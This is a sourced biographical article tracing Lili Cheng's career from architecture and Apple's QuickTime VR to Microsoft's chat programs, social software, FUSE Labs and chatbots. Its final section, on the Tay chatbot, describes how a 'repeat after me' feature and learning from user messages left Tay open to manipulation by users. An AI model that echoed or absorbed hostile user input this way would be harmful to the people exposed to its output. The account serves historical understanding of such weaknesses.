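# Lili Cheng's career: from architecture and Apple to Microsoft AI and Research

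## Architecture, interactive media and Apple, to 1995

Lili Cheng is a software designer and research executive at Microsoft. She trained as an architect, practised in Tokyo and Los Angeles, studied interactive media at New York University and worked on digital video at Apple before joining Microsoft in 1995. Since then she has moved between research and commercial software, working mostly on programs that let people talk to one another or to a machine. She now runs Microsoft Research Americas, the company's laboratories in Redmond, New England, New York City and Montreal.

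The dates of her Microsoft posts come mainly from her current company biography, Microsoft's *Lili Cheng*, and from O'Reilly's *Lili Cheng*. The dates before 1995 are partly reconstructed.

- From 1987: architect at Nihon Sekkei, Tokyo
- To about 1990: urban designer at Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, Los Angeles
- About 1990 to 1993: graduate student at New York University
- 1992 to 1995: interface designer at Apple, at first as an intern
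- 1995 to 2001: Virtual Worlds Group, Microsoft Research (the chat programs V-Chat and Comic Chat)
- 2001 to 2004: founder and manager of the Social Computing Group, Microsoft Research
- 2004 to 2006: director of user experience for Windows, during the making of Windows Vista
- About 2006 to 2009: director of the Creative Systems Group, Microsoft Research
- 2009 to 2016: head of FUSE Labs, a group for social software and later for chatbots
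- By 2017: corporate vice president in the AI and Research division, for developers' AI tools
- By 2024: corporate vice president for Copilot Studio, with which businesses build AI assistants
- Now: corporate vice president and managing director, Microsoft Research Americas

The list includes both Microsoft Research and product groups, a distinction that matters inside Microsoft. In August 2011, Sharon Pian Chan of the Seattle Times reported that Microsoft Research had a staff of 850, whose job was to do research and publish it in academic journals. Her profile of Cheng survives in a reprint by Social Business Today, *Tech-savvy dreamer runs Microsoft's social-media lab* (2011). Microsoft then spent $9 billion a year on "research and development", including the cost of developing products like the next Windows. A product group, such as Windows, Bing or Azure, builds software for customers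 and has to ship it by a date, so a product manager usually has to get a release out even when an idea fails, while a researcher can drop the idea.

Cheng was a general manager and a distinguished engineer at the same time at FUSE Labs, according to NYU Tisch's *Lili Cheng*. A general manager at Microsoft runs a lab or a business unit. Distinguished engineer is a senior rank on the company's technical ladder, which is based on engineering standing rather than staff size. Corporate vice president, another of her ranks, is an executive position senior to general manager, and typically carries responsibility for a large organisation or a family of products.

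### Tokyo and Los Angeles

Cheng took her architecture degree at Cornell, one of the first schools to adopt the personal computer as a design tool. In 1987 she moved to Tokyo and found work at Nihon Sekkei, an architecture and design firm, according to a 2016 Fast Company profile excerpted in Study Architecture's *Cornell Grad Builds Chatbots at Microsoft*. Among the firm's 300 people, she was the only woman and the only one who spoke no Japanese. More than twenty years later, when she was running a social-software lab, she still brought up that sort of experience, saying, "It's really easy for me to imagine the person who is left out."

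After Tokyo, she worked on urban design in the Los Angeles office of Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, a large American architecture firm. Mediamatic's *Lili Cheng* describes her as working on urban public spaces in both cities. She is a licensed architect.

The Org's *Lili Cheng* credits her with designing the Gas Company Tower, a Los Angeles skyscraper, and Canary Wharf, the London office district. An earlier company biography, Microsoft's *Lili Cheng*, also names Canary Wharf, but oddly lists it as an example of her projects "in Tokyo and Los Angeles". Neither source specifies what she did on these developments. "Worked on" is safer than "designed", because projects of that size occupy big teams for years and Cheng was in her early to mid twenties. The Org is also not very reliable on her career, since it has her joining Microsoft Research in 2006, eleven years late.

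A trip to New York drew Cheng away from architecture. There she met people who were mixing computers with art and design, including several members of the young MIT Media Lab and Red Burns, who headed New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program. Cheng went back to Los Angeles, resigned and enrolled under Burns, though she has said she had only a vague idea of what these people did. Explaining the move later, she told Fast Company that building cities is "very permanent", whereas a design on a computer vanishes when the designer switches the computer off. She told the Seattle Times that architecture was "a pretty old, established profession" and the computer was "really open-ended".

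Cheng has drawn parallels between architecture and software. She has said that an architect's biggest failure is to design a space that nobody comes to use, and that the same is true of social media. Study Architecture reports that Windows "felt like an urban design project" to her. In this comparison, the software corresponds to the structures, the interface to the systems that connect them, and the desktop to open space, and the designer has to ask where people will gather. These remarks date from 2011 and 2016, and hindsight may have made the connection seem neater, but her work as a student is evidence that it was real at the time.

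### The Interactive Telecommunications Program

Burns's program, part of the Tisch School of the Arts, taught people from other fields to make things with communications technology. Dan O'Sullivan, who made several of the program's projects in this period, describes a group of 1991 broadcasts in NYU ITP's *Window Shows*. Viewers of Manhattan cable television controlled the picture with their telephone buttons. In one show, viewers were asked to hold hands through the screen, and callers could speak on air. In another, they went at their own pace through the steps for turning off the television set.

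YORB, the more ambitious successor, began in 1993. It was a television program in the form of a three-dimensional town, and it aired three nights a week. Callers moved through the town by pressing telephone buttons and found pictures, sounds and video that other viewers had sent in by modem, fax or telephone. In O'Sullivan's description at NYU ITP, "urban design, architecture and interior design become interface tools". The program ran on an improvised system. A graphics workstation at the university's medical school drew the town in real time and sent the picture across Manhattan, while a Macintosh running HyperCard, Apple's kit for building simple interactive programs, supplied the media. The telephone company NYNEX paid for the program.

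Mediamatic credits Cheng with the user interface of YORB. O'Sullivan writes that he conceived, designed and programmed the show, and does not mention her. Both accounts can be right if she designed how viewers navigated and he built the system, but only Mediamatic supports her role. If Mediamatic is correct, the architect's first substantial interface was a town where strangers met, which is close to what she later built at Microsoft.

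YORB continued after Cheng left. *Yorb* (West, 1995) describes a later version in which up to four callers talked live while one of them, the pilot, steered. A visitor who had seen YORB in 1994 found it off the air by 1998, according to City College of San Francisco's *1994*.

Sources disagree about the dates of these years. Chan says Cheng entered the university at 23, which would be between 1988 and 1990, while Fast Company says she was still an architect in her "mid-twenties" and graduated in 1993. Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng* dates the master's degree to 2009, when she was setting up FUSE Labs, which must be a mistake. The same profile and The Org say she started at Apple in 1993, but Cheng's own entry on *The Apple HI Alumni (AHA) Page*, a directory of former Apple interface designers, begins with a 1992 project, and an Apple patent application from that November supports the earlier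 date. The sequence that fits best is Tokyo from 1987, Los Angeles, New York from about 1990, an Apple internship in 1992 while she was still a student, the degree in 1993, and Apple until 1995.

### From navigable movies to a patent

O'Sullivan had taken the same route to Apple before her. In 1991 he interned there under Mike Mills in the Human Interface Group, which Joy Mountford directed. QuickTime, Apple's new video software, treated a movie as a sequence of frames in time, but O'Sullivan wanted the frames to represent directions in space. His team climbed a tower of the Golden Gate Bridge and used a computer-controlled camera to photograph the view in every direction. A viewer could then look around by moving from frame to frame. Apple showed the result at the MacWorld trade show. By O'Sullivan's account at NYU ITP, the "navigable movies" project that followed eventually became QuickTime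 VR.

Cheng's first internship was at Apple too, on QuickTime. Coming from New York and Los Angeles, she found the barefoot staff in company T-shirts "so uncool". Her directory entry for 1992 reads "Russian Palace project with Mike Mills and Laura Teodosio". An Apple team had travelled to a summer palace outside St Petersburg and recorded all its rooms with a motorised camera, and Apple published the footage on a QuickTime disc. O'Sullivan, who made the trip, describes it at NYU ITP as the first navigable scene ever published. He does not list Cheng among the people he worked with, so she probably worked on the footage after the trip.

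A patent, *Navigable viewing system* (Cheng, Mills and colleagues, 2000), supports this. It names four inventors: Cheng, Mills, Teodosio and Mitchell Yawitz. Apple first applied in November 1992, abandoned two applications and obtained the patent only in September 2000. In the full text, available on Google Patents under the same title, the inventors begin with a problem in navigable movies. They write that someone who sees a room one frame at a time has "tunnel vision", with no overview, no sense of where they are or have been, and no way to jump to another spot.

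Their solution was to show two pictures at once. The camera records the room as a grid of frames. The program shrinks and trims the frames and lays them side by side in one wide overview, and the author adjusts their spacing and overlap until the overview looks right. When a viewer clicks on the overview, the program converts the click's position into a frame number and shows that frame, enlarged, in a detail window. An outline marks the place on the overview, and earlier outlines remain as a trail that another person can replay later. A click can also lead to something outside the original footage, such as a close view of a teacup in a cabinet or the room behind a closed door.

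This is Cheng's best-documented work at Apple, and it is strictly interface work. The camera rig and the video software already existed, and the four inventors added a way for a person to stay oriented.

### QuickTime VR

QuickTime VR replaced the grid of frames with a single picture. Its principal inventor was Shenchang Eric Chen, who worked in the computer graphics program of Apple's Advanced Technology Group, the company's research arm. His paper *QuickTime VR* (1995) describes the goal as a virtual scene that an ordinary personal computer could display without special hardware. Three-dimensional models took a lot of labour to build and strained the computers of the time. Movies took up a lot of storage because an author had to record every view in advance. Chen instead stored one panorama for each standpoint and computed the views from it.

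The creator of a scene first chose the standpoints, five to ten feet apart indoors. At each one, a photographer mounted a camera sideways on a tripod and took perhaps twelve pictures in a full circle, each overlapping the next by about half. The camera had to turn about its optical centre, because otherwise near objects would shift against far ones and the pictures would not fit together. After a lab had scanned the film, a program called the stitcher found matching detail in the overlaps, aligned neighbouring pictures and blended their brightness. It took about five minutes per panorama and succeeded unaided about eight times in ten. The result was a cylindrical panorama about 2,500 pixels wide that covered the full circle.

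Next the author marked "hot spots", regions that responded to a click, by painting them in code colours on a second image of the scene. If a scene had several standpoints, the author linked them and matched their directions by hand, so that a viewer moving between them kept facing the same way. Software then cut each panorama into 24 vertical strips and compressed it to around 500 kilobytes, small enough for more than a thousand to fit on a CD-ROM.

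As the viewer looked around, the player flattened part of the cylinder onto the screen. In this geometry, the viewer stands on the axis of a cylinder of radius *f*, and the screen is a flat sheet that touches the cylinder straight ahead. A point on the screen, *x* to the side and *y* above eye level, corresponds to the point on the cylinder at an angle of arctan(*x*/*f*) from straight ahead and at a height of *fy*/√(*x*² + *f*²). The height shrinks as *x* grows, so the straight top of a wall appears as a curve in a panorama. The player reversed that distortion every time the viewer turned, and it decompressed only the strips in view. It applied the same correction to hot spots, so they stayed attached to their objects. For sideways turns, it updated the view 29.5 times a second on an 80-megahertz PowerPC and about six times a second on a common 486 machine. It showed a coarser picture during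 movement and sharpened it when the viewer stopped.

Users could not look straight up or down, the scene had to be still, and they could move only by jumping from one panorama to another. A companion player, developed directly from the navigable movies, let users turn single objects around, using frames shot from all sides. The method worked commercially. For a Star Trek CD-ROM, a team made more than two hundred panoramas of the starship *Enterprise* in under two months.

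Microsoft writes that Cheng "developed" QuickTime VR, which overstates her role if it means she devised the method. According to Chen, Gavin Miller's work inspired the panoramic player, and Chen and Miller patented the flattening algorithm. Michael Chen worked on the user interface and the object player, Richard Mander on interface design and user studies, and Ian Small on the engineering. Chen lists Cheng as one of three interns, with Chase Garfinkle and Patrick Teo, who "helped in shaping up the project". According to O'Sullivan at NYU ITP, he, Cheng and Michael Chen developed software and interfaces for controlling the first series of panoramas made with the stitcher, a set of twenty scenes, and for synchronizing recorded sound with them. So she helped work out how people would control the panoramas while that was still an open question.

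### QuickTime Conferencing

Her directory entry for 1994 then lists QuickTime Conferencing, with Eric Hoffert and Dean Blackketter. The software carried live sound, video and shared data between Macintosh computers on a network. Blackketter's *Connecting Users With QuickTime Conferencing* describes it as a platform for other programmers to build on rather than a single application. It supported two-person calls, group meetings and broadcasts, and participants could join or leave during a conference.

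To place a call, a user opened a browser and chose a name from the local network, typed an internet address or picked an electronic business card. A central piece of software, the conference component, made the connection and notified the application whenever a call came in or someone joined. Each participant appeared with a small control strip, modelled on the one QuickTime users already knew from playing movies, with added buttons for taking a snapshot and recording. The sender's strip had a moving microphone gauge, and the receiver's had a volume control. For broadcasts, Apple also devised a method in which the sender transmitted one copy of the video and routers passed it only to networks where somebody was watching.

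Cheng's membership of the project is well supported, but the sources don't establish which features she worked on. She belonged to the interface research team, and the call browser and control strips are the sort of thing an interface researcher would have worked on. However, Blackketter does not name her, and her own line in the directory gives no details of who designed which part.

Apple supplied the software with selected Power Macintosh models, and in 1995 it was still planning a kit for calls over digital telephone lines (Apple, 1995). UNC's *Historical Reference* lists version 1.5 of the software as discontinued and says it did not follow H.323, the common standard for video calls over computer networks.

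## Virtual worlds, social computing and Windows, 1995–2009

The Virtual Worlds Group was barely a year old when Cheng joined it in 1995. Linda Stone, a former teacher and children's librarian who had spent seven years at Apple, believed that people would use the internet to talk to one another as well as to find things to read and watch. In 1994 she took the idea to Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer. He introduced her to a developer with the same interest, and she and the developer started the group. In a profile of Stone, Microsoft (1998) describes her as the group's director and Cheng as a lead program manager. Cheng "ended up running it", according to Social Business Today, so she probably took over between late 1998 and 2001, when she founded her own group.

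### V-Chat

The group's first product was V-Chat, a set of virtual worlds where people appeared as avatars and talked to one another. Microsoft announced it on 30 November 1995 for MSN, its online service. Mediamatic calls Cheng a key member of the team that created V-Chat, although she could have worked on the first release for at most eleven months.

A V-Chat window showed a three-dimensional room with space for 25 people and a box for typed messages. Each avatar was a flat picture with twenty frames, which showed the direction it faced and seven gestures, including a wave, a shrug and a flirt. Users chose one of twenty standard avatars, borrowed one that another user had made, or drew their own. The program ran on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a public standard for text chat, which carried the avatars' positions and gestures along with the words. People with plain IRC software could join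 the same conversation, but without an avatar.

Everyone in a room received every public message, wherever their avatars stood, so users had no practical reason to walk up to each other or turn to face each other. Three of Cheng's colleagues at Microsoft Research, Smith, Farnham and Drucker, studied whether users did so anyway. *The Social Life of Small Graphical Chat Spaces*, which Cheng did not co-write, reports their survey of 150 users and their logs of activity in three of the busiest rooms. They modelled the study on William H. Whyte's research on how people move and come to rest in parks and plazas, which an urban designer would have known. The paper gives the logging period as 119 days, but the stated dates, 22 October 1998 to 16 January 1999, are only 86 days apart.

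To test whether position mattered, Smith and colleagues selected messages that contained another user's name and treated that person as the addressee. They then compared how the speaker stood in relation to the addressee and to someone chosen at random. Speakers stood closer to the addressee, though still at some distance. They also faced the addressee more directly, at an average of 63 degrees off a straight gaze, against 72 degrees for the random person. This difference in angle is statistically significant but not large, and 63 degrees is still closer to sideways than to face to face. The text of the messages provides better evidence that users communicated partly through their avatars. V-Chat users named an addressee in 14% of their messages and IRC users in 26%, as one would expect if V-Chat users could show whom they meant by turning towards them.

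Of the 35,024 user names in the logs, 44% appeared only once, and 61% of people never posted a message. The average visit lasted 6.6 minutes. Frequent visitors gestured and moved less than one-time visitors. People with a single visit made 0.57 gestures and 5.9 changes of position a minute, compared with 0.13 and 2.0 for those with more than forty visits. Custom avatars were more common among frequent users, worn by 21% of one-time visitors and 76% of the most frequent users. When people switched from a standard avatar to a custom one, others in the room were more likely to be facing them. In the survey, 20% of users said they liked making and seeing avatars best, while 4% chose gestures.

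Smith and colleagues conclude that the three-dimensional features enhance social interaction. The evidence is strongest for custom avatars, but the comparison with text users is mixed. Among people who spoke at least once, 75% of V-Chat users came back, against 30% of IRC users, but the IRC users posted more than four times as many messages a minute. The IRC users also had no avatars in a room where others did, and the researchers concede that they may have stayed away because they felt like outsiders.

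### Comic Chat

Comic Chat showed online conversations as a comic strip instead of in a virtual room. David Kurlander, a Microsoft researcher, writes in *Project Resources* that he proposed it, wrote the first code in 1995, and wrote the research paper with Tim Skelly and David Salesin. In a three-dimensional chat, people had to steer their avatars and choose gestures while they talked, and afterwards they had only a text transcript. Kurlander wanted people just to type, while software arranged the characters and their gestures and the strip served as the record. His team gave real chat transcripts to Jim Woodring, a comic artist, who drew them by hand. The programmers then tried to work out the rules behind his drawings.

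When a user typed a line, the program searched it for cues to a pose. A smiley made the character smile, capital letters made it shout, "hello" made it wave, and a sentence that began with "I" made it point to itself. If two cues conflicted, the program followed the one with the higher priority. It did not interpret the sentence as a whole. The user could override the chosen pose with an "emotion wheel", a circle with emotions around the rim and a neutral face at the centre. The farther the user dragged the pointer from the centre, the stronger the emotion became.

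Next the program chose up to five characters for the panel, always including the speakers and usually the people they were addressing. To arrange them, it scored layouts with penalty points and looked for a low total. A speaker facing away from the addressee added 40 points, and an addressee facing away from the speaker added 4. Each character standing between the two added another 4, and each change of neighbour since the previous panel added 1. The program placed the characters one at a time, testing each free position with the character facing either way and keeping the best, rather than trying every combination.

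Word balloons were harder because their position determines the order in which people read them. The program placed them from top to bottom and left to right in the order of the conversation, and kept a clear channel below each one for the tail that points to the speaker. If a new balloon would block an earlier tail, the program moved or narrowed the new one. It started a new panel if the balloon still did not fit, if the panel would hold more than five characters, or if someone already in it spoke again. Finally, it zoomed in as far as it could without cutting a character off at the neck or ankles. Each participant's computer did all this separately, so two people in one conversation could see different strips.

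Microsoft released Comic Chat with Internet Explorer 3 in the summer of 1996, later renamed it Microsoft Chat and shipped it with Windows 98. Kurlander writes in *Comic Chat* that there were millions of copies in 24 languages. He reports that newcomers liked the comics most, while people with years of text chat experience preferred plain text. The strips worked well in small rooms but became hard to follow with twenty or more people. They also changed what people talked about, which he had not foreseen. Users who picked the space alien, for example, often discussed flying saucers. In 2001 MSN closed its comic chat servers in favour of a smaller chat window that left space for advertisements, a decision that Kurlander calls "boneheaded" and blames for destroying much of the community.

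Cheng's part in this was secondary. She did not co-write the paper, and Kurlander does not name her among the 22 people he thanks for helping to create and deliver the program. However, he writes that the Virtual Worlds Group helped him turn the prototype into a product for its first release, which is the most likely basis for Microsoft's statement that she worked on Comic Chat.

### HutchWorld

Cheng had a much larger role in HutchWorld, an online space for cancer patients. Stone had the idea after a doctor wrongly diagnosed her with a chronic inflammatory disease on her fortieth birthday and she found searching the web for information slow and tedious. She wanted one place that offered both information and company. Stone's group built HutchWorld with the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, known as the Hutch, and Mediamatic credits Cheng with leading the design and development.

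A transplant weakens the immune system, so patients at the Hutch had to limit their contact with other people when they most wanted support. HutchWorld reproduced the centre's outpatient lobby in three dimensions, with a volunteer at the reception desk. Patients and relatives appeared as avatars made from photographs or drawings. They could read one another's profiles, leave messages for someone who had been through a similar treatment, talk in public or in private rooms, and put virtual flowers in a mailbox. HutchWorld also had an auditorium, a library and a space where children at the Hutch's school could share their drawings. In September 1998 Microsoft planned to start with a few families that autumn and to open HutchWorld to a broad audience a year later.

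HutchWorld ran on the Virtual Worlds Platform, a toolkit that other developers could use to build their own worlds. Mediamatic credits Cheng with a major role in the platform. Stone told Microsoft that thinking software could create communities was "like saying communities form out of cement". She wanted to give existing communities something to use.

Cheng wrote up the project in 2000 with four colleagues, including Stone and Shelly Farnham, who had co-written the V-Chat study. They described lessons about designing for a specific audience, deployment, measuring the effect on patients' well-being, and the difficulties of collaboration between technologists, medical staff and researchers. In a later controlled clinical study of bone marrow transplant patients and their caregivers, internet access and HutchWorld together helped protect participants against the loss of life satisfaction and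 social support that followed the transplant. This result doesn't establish how much HutchWorld contributed beyond internet access.

The connection may have mattered more, since participants used the internet particularly to seek support from family and friends. Cheng likewise told the newsletter Microsoft Watch that people had wanted to talk to their own friends and families more than to other cancer patients. "It made us go back to the individual," she said. Channel Insider published an edited version of the article as *Will Microsoft’s ‘Wallop’ Pack a Punch in the Enterprise?* (2003).

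### The Social Computing Group and Wallop

Social computing is the study and design of software that people use to interact with one another. Cheng founded the Social Computing Group in Microsoft Research in 2001. Its best-known project, Wallop, applied the lesson of HutchWorld by starting each user with people they already knew instead of having strangers meet in a lobby.

The group explained some of its reasoning in a talk in February 2004. According to Interconnected's *People-to-People* (2004), a set of notes on the talk, the speakers had learned from V-Chat and related projects that people need lasting identities and ways to represent themselves, and that a space needs enough people in it. They also said that three quarters of online groups had fewer than 20 members. They warned researchers to take care when withdrawing an experiment, because people had been using it to meet and socialise.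 Comic Chat's users had experienced such a withdrawal three years earlier.

Wallop combined a blog with photo sharing, e-mail and instant messaging. Users could add Wallop to their messaging contacts and send it a picture, which would then appear on their blog. Wallop also drew on several Microsoft research prototypes. One of them, Personal Map, worked out a person's relationships from their contacts with others, so that users didn't have to sort their address books by hand. Microsoft's *Rashid*, notes on a 2003 speech by Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research, says that once the software had identified a social group, it could work out which shared files mattered to that group.

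Cheng demonstrated Wallop during that speech, at Microsoft's developer conference in October 2003, when about 100 people connected with Microsoft Research were testing it. The photo-sharing site Flickr did not open until the following February. MIT Technology Review's *A Picture Worth 1,000 E-Mails* described Wallop as taking the idea of photographs as conversation starters several steps further than Flickr did. But Wallop stayed a research project while its competitors opened to the public.

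On 25 April 2006, Microsoft (2006) announced that it was spinning out its Wallop technology to a new company, Wallop Inc., with Karl Jacob as chief executive and funding from the venture firm Bay Partners. TahawulTech's *Microsoft's new lab pushes social networking boundaries*, a 2009 interview with Cheng, incorrectly dates the spin-out to 2004. Other social networks grew through friends of friends, but Wallop Inc. promised algorithms that built and maintained a person's network from their actual interactions, an idea close to Personal Map.

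The site opened that September, by invitation only. InformationWeek's *Microsoft's Spin-Off Social Network Site Debuts* (2006) reports that Wallop had $10 million in venture capital and that Microsoft kept a stake. The company planned to make money by selling decorations for profile pages, with 70% of each sale going to the outside developer who made the item. It had moved some way from Cheng's quiet tool for families and friends towards self-expression, which V-Chat had also allowed through homemade avatars.

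TahawulTech also lists Photostory among the group's prototypes and says it shipped in Windows. The program let people combine photographs with music and spoken narration and send the result to others. In *The Life of a Digital Photo*, Ross credits it to the researcher Dave Vronay, who wanted to recreate the feeling of a family telling stories around an album. Cheng was therefore probably involved as a manager.

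In 2004 Cheng launched the Social Computing Symposium, an informal annual meeting of researchers and developers who worked on social software. One year the participants wrote short plays and performed them with puppets and found objects, and in another they sang karaoke and then broke into a closed hotel pool. The discussion sometimes touched on architecture, Cheng's first profession. A city planning commissioner who attended in 2005 writes, in Microsoft's *Social Computing Symposium 2005 Reflections*, that she applied ideas from planning to her own designs for social software, and ideas from social software to planning. The commissioner also cites a developer at the blog search company Technorati who had noticed how often participants compared social software with urban architecture. The meeting continued after Cheng left the group, and in *Social Computing Symposium 2013*, Cheng and Lawley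 (2013) were still welcoming participants.

### Sapphire and Windows Vista

Sapphire was a proposal to extend the group's ideas to the whole of Windows. Windows stored work in files and folders, so users had to remember where they had put things. Sapphire would instead organise it around people, projects and events, which Microsoft describes as the way people "think about their lives". It would group related items using metadata, the information attached to a file, such as its author and date. With Personal Map's data on who was close to whom, a computer could then bring together a colleague, that colleague's messages and the documents they shared with the user.

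In 2003, Cheng was already presenting this as a product plan. In *Microsoft Research Packs Wallop*, Taft (2003) reports her saying that parts of Wallop would go into Longhorn, the next version of Windows, and that Longhorn would automatically associate people, groups and data. Rashid and Bill Gates took an interest in her ideas for Windows and made her director of user experience for the release, which Microsoft eventually sold as Windows Vista. It is unclear how much of Sapphire survived in Vista, but it seems to have helped Cheng's career more than it helped the finished system.

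She had been leading a research group, and in the new job she managed about 200 people whose software would run on 100 million computers. According to NYU Tisch, she oversaw design, user research, user assistance (the help a program gives its users) and advanced development.

Other people led the separate parts of this work. Tjeerd Hoek, director of user experience design, managed the team that designed the interface. He told istartedsomething (2007) that he had spent five years on Longhorn, so the design was under way well before Cheng arrived. Gayna Williams ran user research, with a staff of usability engineers, ethnographers and data miners. Their methods, which Williams lists in *Innovation on User Research Methods during the development of Windows Vista*, included personas (invented users who stand for a type of customer), benchmarking, tests of whether people found the product desirable,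 instrumentation that recorded how they used it, and ethnography (observing people in their own surroundings). Women of IxD calls Cheng "the lead for the Windows Vista release", which is too broad, because she was responsible for the user experience and the engineering of Windows was a much larger enterprise.

Accounts of Cheng's career date her Windows post to either 2004–2006 or 2006–2009. The earlier dates are almost certainly right. NYU Tisch and TahawulTech both give them, and Connected Social Media's *Microsoft Director of Windows User Experience Lili Cheng* (2006), a podcast from that September, describes her as already in the job. By the time Vista went on sale in January 2007, Julie Larson-Green had moved from Office to oversee the design of Windows after Vista, according to istartedsomething (2007). If Cheng had stayed until 2009, she would also have had no time for her next post.

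Cheng returned to Microsoft Research as director of the Creative Systems Group. Some colleagues saw the move as a demotion. "People here were like, 'Did you do something wrong?'" she recalled in Chan's profile. The usual course was to rise further in the Windows organisation, but she said she "wanted to create things", and she had come to think a very small team could often try out an idea more easily. She led the group until October 2009, when Microsoft merged it with two other labs to form FUSE Labs.

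## FUSE Labs, Tay and the Bot Framework, 2009–2017

Ray Ozzie, Bill Gates's successor as Microsoft's chief software architect, announced FUSE Labs in a memo to staff on 8 October 2009. He made Cheng its general manager, reporting directly to him. The lab combined her Creative Systems Group with two groups Ozzie already ran, Rich Media Labs in Redmond and Startup Labs in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Ozzie wanted the lab to work in areas where Microsoft's existing "missions, structures, tempo or risk" might make the company miss a threat or an opportunity, according to Xconomy's *Memo from Ray Ozzie*. In Xconomy's *Microsoft’s New Head of FUSE Labs, Lili Cheng, on Strategy, Social Computing*, Cheng says the lab would "bridge the gap" between research and products, with projects two to five years from the market.

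Her own group must have been tiny, since she inherited about 70 people from the other two and ended up with about 80. The thirty-odd employees of Startup Labs stayed in Massachusetts, though their founding director left the company. Cheng split her time between the coasts. Her Microsoft biography also lists a third site, a machine learning group in Cambridge, England.

The lab soon shrank. It had 30 people in August 2011, and The Next Web's *Meet FUSE Labs, the formerly-obscure Microsoft division that built So.cl* (2012) counted 23 the following May. Chan's 2011 profile presents the small staff as Cheng's preference after the large teams at Windows, but the lab had started out nearly three times as large. By 2012 Ozzie had left Microsoft and FUSE had become part of Microsoft Research, so the loss of its sponsor may explain the smaller staff better than Cheng's preference does.

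### Bing's Twitter search

Microsoft launched Twitter search in Bing on 21 October 2009. That was only 13 days after Ozzie's memo, so the prototype must have come from one of the groups he had merged. Cheng told TahawulTech that the project was "very experimental" until the Bing team saw it and wanted to release it. "We just ship with the product team," she said. She liked releasing first versions this way because a developer who doesn't release social software has "no idea if it works or not".

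Twitter supplied Bing with its "firehose", the complete live stream of public tweets. Bing first removed duplicates and adult content, which delayed results. When the search journalist Danny Sullivan tried it on the first day, Bing's newest tweet on a subject was a minute old, while Twitter's own search had three that were half a minute old. His review for Search Engine Land, *Up Close With Bing’s Twitter Search Engine*, is the best account of how the ranking worked.

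A results page had tweets at the top and popular links at the bottom. Most links on Twitter were shortened addresses, and two people sharing the same article could easily post different addresses. Bing followed each address to the page it led to and indexed the text, so it could count both tweets towards one article. It ranked articles by how recent the link was, how many people were sharing it, and how much authority those people had. It estimated authority from signs such as a person's number of followers and how often others repeated their tweets. Under each article it showed up to two tweets, chosen in much the same way. Microsoft did not say how much weight each factor had.

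Users could also sort tweets by "best match" instead of by time. Sullivan tested this with a false rumour that the musician Kanye West had died. The top result correctly denied it, but it was a copy of a Miami Herald tweet, posted by someone with a quarter of the newspaper's followers. A spam link offering a ringtone appeared further down. Sean Suchter, who ran Bing's Search Technology Center, agreed that the Herald should probably have appeared and blamed a glitch for the unexpanded spam link.

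Cheng's biography says the project "analyzed shared links to surface super fresh content", which suggests that link analysis was the lab's main contribution. The project also used the second account opened on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. *Microsoft Uses Twitter, Facebook Firehose Feeds for Bing Social* (Boulton, 2010) reports that Bing added public Facebook posts in June 2010 and renamed the service Bing Social. Facebook restricted its data more than Twitter did. Apart from posts on fan pages, Bing could show only links that were popular among users who shared with everyone, and only in aggregate.

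### Kodu, Docs.com, Montage and So.cl

Cheng brought Kodu with her from the Creative Systems Group. It let children build video games with an Xbox controller and share them, and at least two schools near Seattle used it. It outlasted most of the lab's experiments. In August 2012 the lab was still extending it, with an update about exploring Mars.

Docs.com, released in April 2010, let Facebook users view and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files with their friends. FUSE built it in four months on the web version of Office 2010, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Launches Project Emporia, Twitter Tool*. The site was a way for Microsoft to find out what people would do with documents on a social network. It was still a trial service at the end of 2011, and Microsoft later closed it.

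Montage instantly assembled a news page on any topic from social media feeds. In August 2011 the lab launched a version about businesses, companycrowd.com. The lab then used Montage's collage feature in So.cl (pronounced "social"), its most visible project.

So.cl combined a social network with Bing. Users could search, then share some of the results as a post or arrange the pictures into a collage. The idea came from the Bing work, in which Cheng's team had watched links spread across Twitter. Shelly Farnham, her colleague from HutchWorld, was one of the researchers. Microsoft accidentally made the site public in July 2011, less than a month after Google launched its own social network, and quickly took it down amid rumours that it was building a rival to Facebook. Cheng denied this in MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Mixes Social Networking With Search*, calling So.cl a research project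 on how search and social networking could help people learn. The site opened to students at the University of Washington, Syracuse and New York University in December 2011, and to everyone in May 2012.

A year after the launch, Cheng (2012) wrote that So.cl had instead become a place where people connected over shared interests through collages. The lab responded with more creative tools and a mobile version in 2013. Cheng had said that only a release could produce this sort of discovery. The change also meant that the original question about learning was no longer a focus.

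### Conversation as a platform

In 2015 Cheng's work turned to bots, programs that people use by conversing with them. Microsoft called the idea behind it "conversation as a platform". According to an abstract for one of her talks, published by Microsoft Research, "Human language is becoming the new user interface, bots the new apps", and digital assistants would be the new browsers. Someone who wanted a pizza could write to the restaurant's bot in a messaging service they already used, or ask an assistant such as Microsoft's Cortana to find the bot, instead of installing the restaurant's app and learning its menus. Cheng's chat programs of the 1990s had helped people talk to each other, whereas bots would let them talk to software.

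Microsoft already had a popular chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which it released in 2014. Microsoft designed it more for companionship than for tasks. It told jokes, recited poetry and could hold a conversation for hundreds of turns. By 2016 it had 20 million registered users, mainly on the Chinese services Weibo and WeChat, according to Neff and Nagy (2016) in *Talking to Bots*. It searched recorded conversations for situations like the current one and ranked the possible answers. Its developers said the recorded situations covered 51% of common human conversations.

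A team in Beijing developed Xiaoice. Cheng spoke about it often, and Bruner calls her "the exec behind Xiaoice and Tay" in a podcast listing for *O'Reilly Bots*. Her Microsoft biography also includes Xiaoice among the projects that came out of the 2015 work, which cannot be right because Xiaoice was already a year old by then. The biography of Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft Research in 2016, also lists both bots. These biographies summarize work that the executives supported or supervised, and they don't show that Cheng helped make Xiaoice.

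### Tay

Tay was meant to do for young Americans what Xiaoice had done in China. Microsoft gave it the persona of a woman aged 18 to 24 who was fond of slang and emojis. A Microsoft researcher said it was "really designed to be entertainment". Tay could tell jokes, play games, read horoscopes and comment on photographs. It described a selfie of Cheng, then 51, as the "cougar in the room". Tay combined Xiaoice's technology with what Microsoft's launch material called "relevant public data" (quoted in Fortune, 2016) and writing by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

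Two features made Tay vulnerable. It would post whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me", and it drew on users' messages when composing later replies to other people. Reason (2016) quotes a developer who said on launch day that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets".

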